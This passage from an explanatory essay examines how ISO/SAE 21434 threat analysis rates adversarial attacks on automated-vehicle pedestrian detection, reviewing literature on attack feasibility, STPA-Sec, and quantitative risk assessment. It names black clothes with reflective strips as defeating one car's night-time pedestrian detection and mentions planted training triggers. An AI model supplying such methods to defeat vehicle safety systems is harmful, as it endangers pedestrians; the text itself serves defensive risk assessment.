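| Equipment | Specialised (4) | Standard (0) |
| Sum and feasibility | 28, very low | 1, high |

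With severe impact, the risk value rises from 2 to 5 on the day the file appears, although neither the car nor the pattern has changed. The rating therefore has much the same defect as a frequency, because it can be accurate for years and then become wrong within a day. An analyst can at least anticipate the change by filling in the right-hand column before anybody posts a file.

Smart card certifiers already do something similar. According to Breier and Hou, they rate the effort of finding an attack separately from the effort of repeating it, which ISO/SAE 21434 does not do. Breier and Hou also propose that analysts treat a hardware component as having no resistance to an attack until the required evidence exists. If the same rule applied to perception, analysts would rate every detector as if a working file were already in circulation until the manufacturer had tested the detector against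 serious attempts to produce one.

Experts also disagree when they apply the same scale. Breier and Hou report that Greiner and colleagues, who are from the industry, criticized the points method for producing inconsistent results that often fail to reflect reality. In particular, analysts interpreted the window of opportunity very differently. Schröder and Breier, in their work on networks for automated driving, concluded that a single value cannot express an attacker's effort.

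Even an accurate rating would measure only how hard an attack is, not how likely anyone is to attempt it. Dropping a stone from a motorway bridge is easy, but very few people do it. A high rating may therefore lead to spending on defences against an attack that never happens. The rating also depends only on the easiest path. Black clothes with reflective strips already defeat a Honda CR-V's pedestrian detection at night, which is enough to make the threat highly feasible, so hardening the detector against computed patterns would not lower the risk value. Breier and Hou use this kind of comparison between paths to decide when a specialised test is not worth its cost. For this car, the comparison suggests fixing the detector's problem with reflective strips first.

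### Earlier ratings of attacks on perception

Pavlitska and colleagues cite an earlier rating of such attacks, *A qualitative AI security risk assessment of autonomous vehicles* (Grosse and Alahi, 2024). Grosse and Alahi reviewed more than 170 papers on attacks against the AI in automated vehicles, including adversarial examples, hidden triggers planted during training, and the copying of models. They introduced qualitative measures for the exposure and severity of each attack. Their "exposure" refers to the attack, which is close to the reading that ISO 26262 does not support, so a safety engineer could not copy their values into a HARA. They concluded that the field needs more realistic evaluations and more studies of complete systems. Pavlitska and colleagues note that this assessment was not a full TARA.

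Ghosh, Zaboli and colleagues applied a TARA to vehicle perception in 2023, with attacks on traffic signs as one of the scenarios. In a doctoral thesis, Ghosh compared the ISO/SAE 21434 procedure with STPA-Sec and proposed an integrated approach. STPA-Sec is a security method that starts from the losses a system must avoid and works back to the control actions that could cause them. For the crossing, an analyst would start with "the car does not brake although a person is in its path" and ask how that could happen. The jacket would be among the answers even if no one had listed the detector's output as an asset, which is an advantage over a TARA that starts with a list of assets.

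Other papers have tried to combine safety and security analysis or to extend the security procedure. *Collaborative Analysis Framework of Safety and Security for Autonomous Vehicles* (Cui, Sabaliauskaite and colleagues, 2019) proposed analysing the two together several years before the Karlsruhe paper. *Navigating Security and Safety Challenges in Autonomous Vehicle Systems* (Rahim, Ali and Barabady, 2025) offers a joint framework based on risk. *TARA 2.0 for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Benyahya, Collen and colleagues) argues that existing TARA methods, designed for conventional vehicles, fall short for automated ones.

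*Risk Assessment for Security Threats and Vulnerabilities of Autonomous Vehicles*, by Chakraborty and Chen (2024) of the University of California, Irvine, comes closest to measuring the risk. It presents what they call the first quantitative risk assessment of physical adversarial attacks on automated vehicles. They observe that a highly successful attack may still pose little danger in daily life, because potential attackers may find it too conspicuous, too expensive or too awkward to set up. The points method in ISO/SAE 21434 partly covers expense and awkwardness through equipment, expertise and time, but it has no separate factor for how noticeable an attack is. That omission matters for the jacket, because bystanders would see only an odd choice of clothes, whereas they might well question somebody setting up a projector beside the road.
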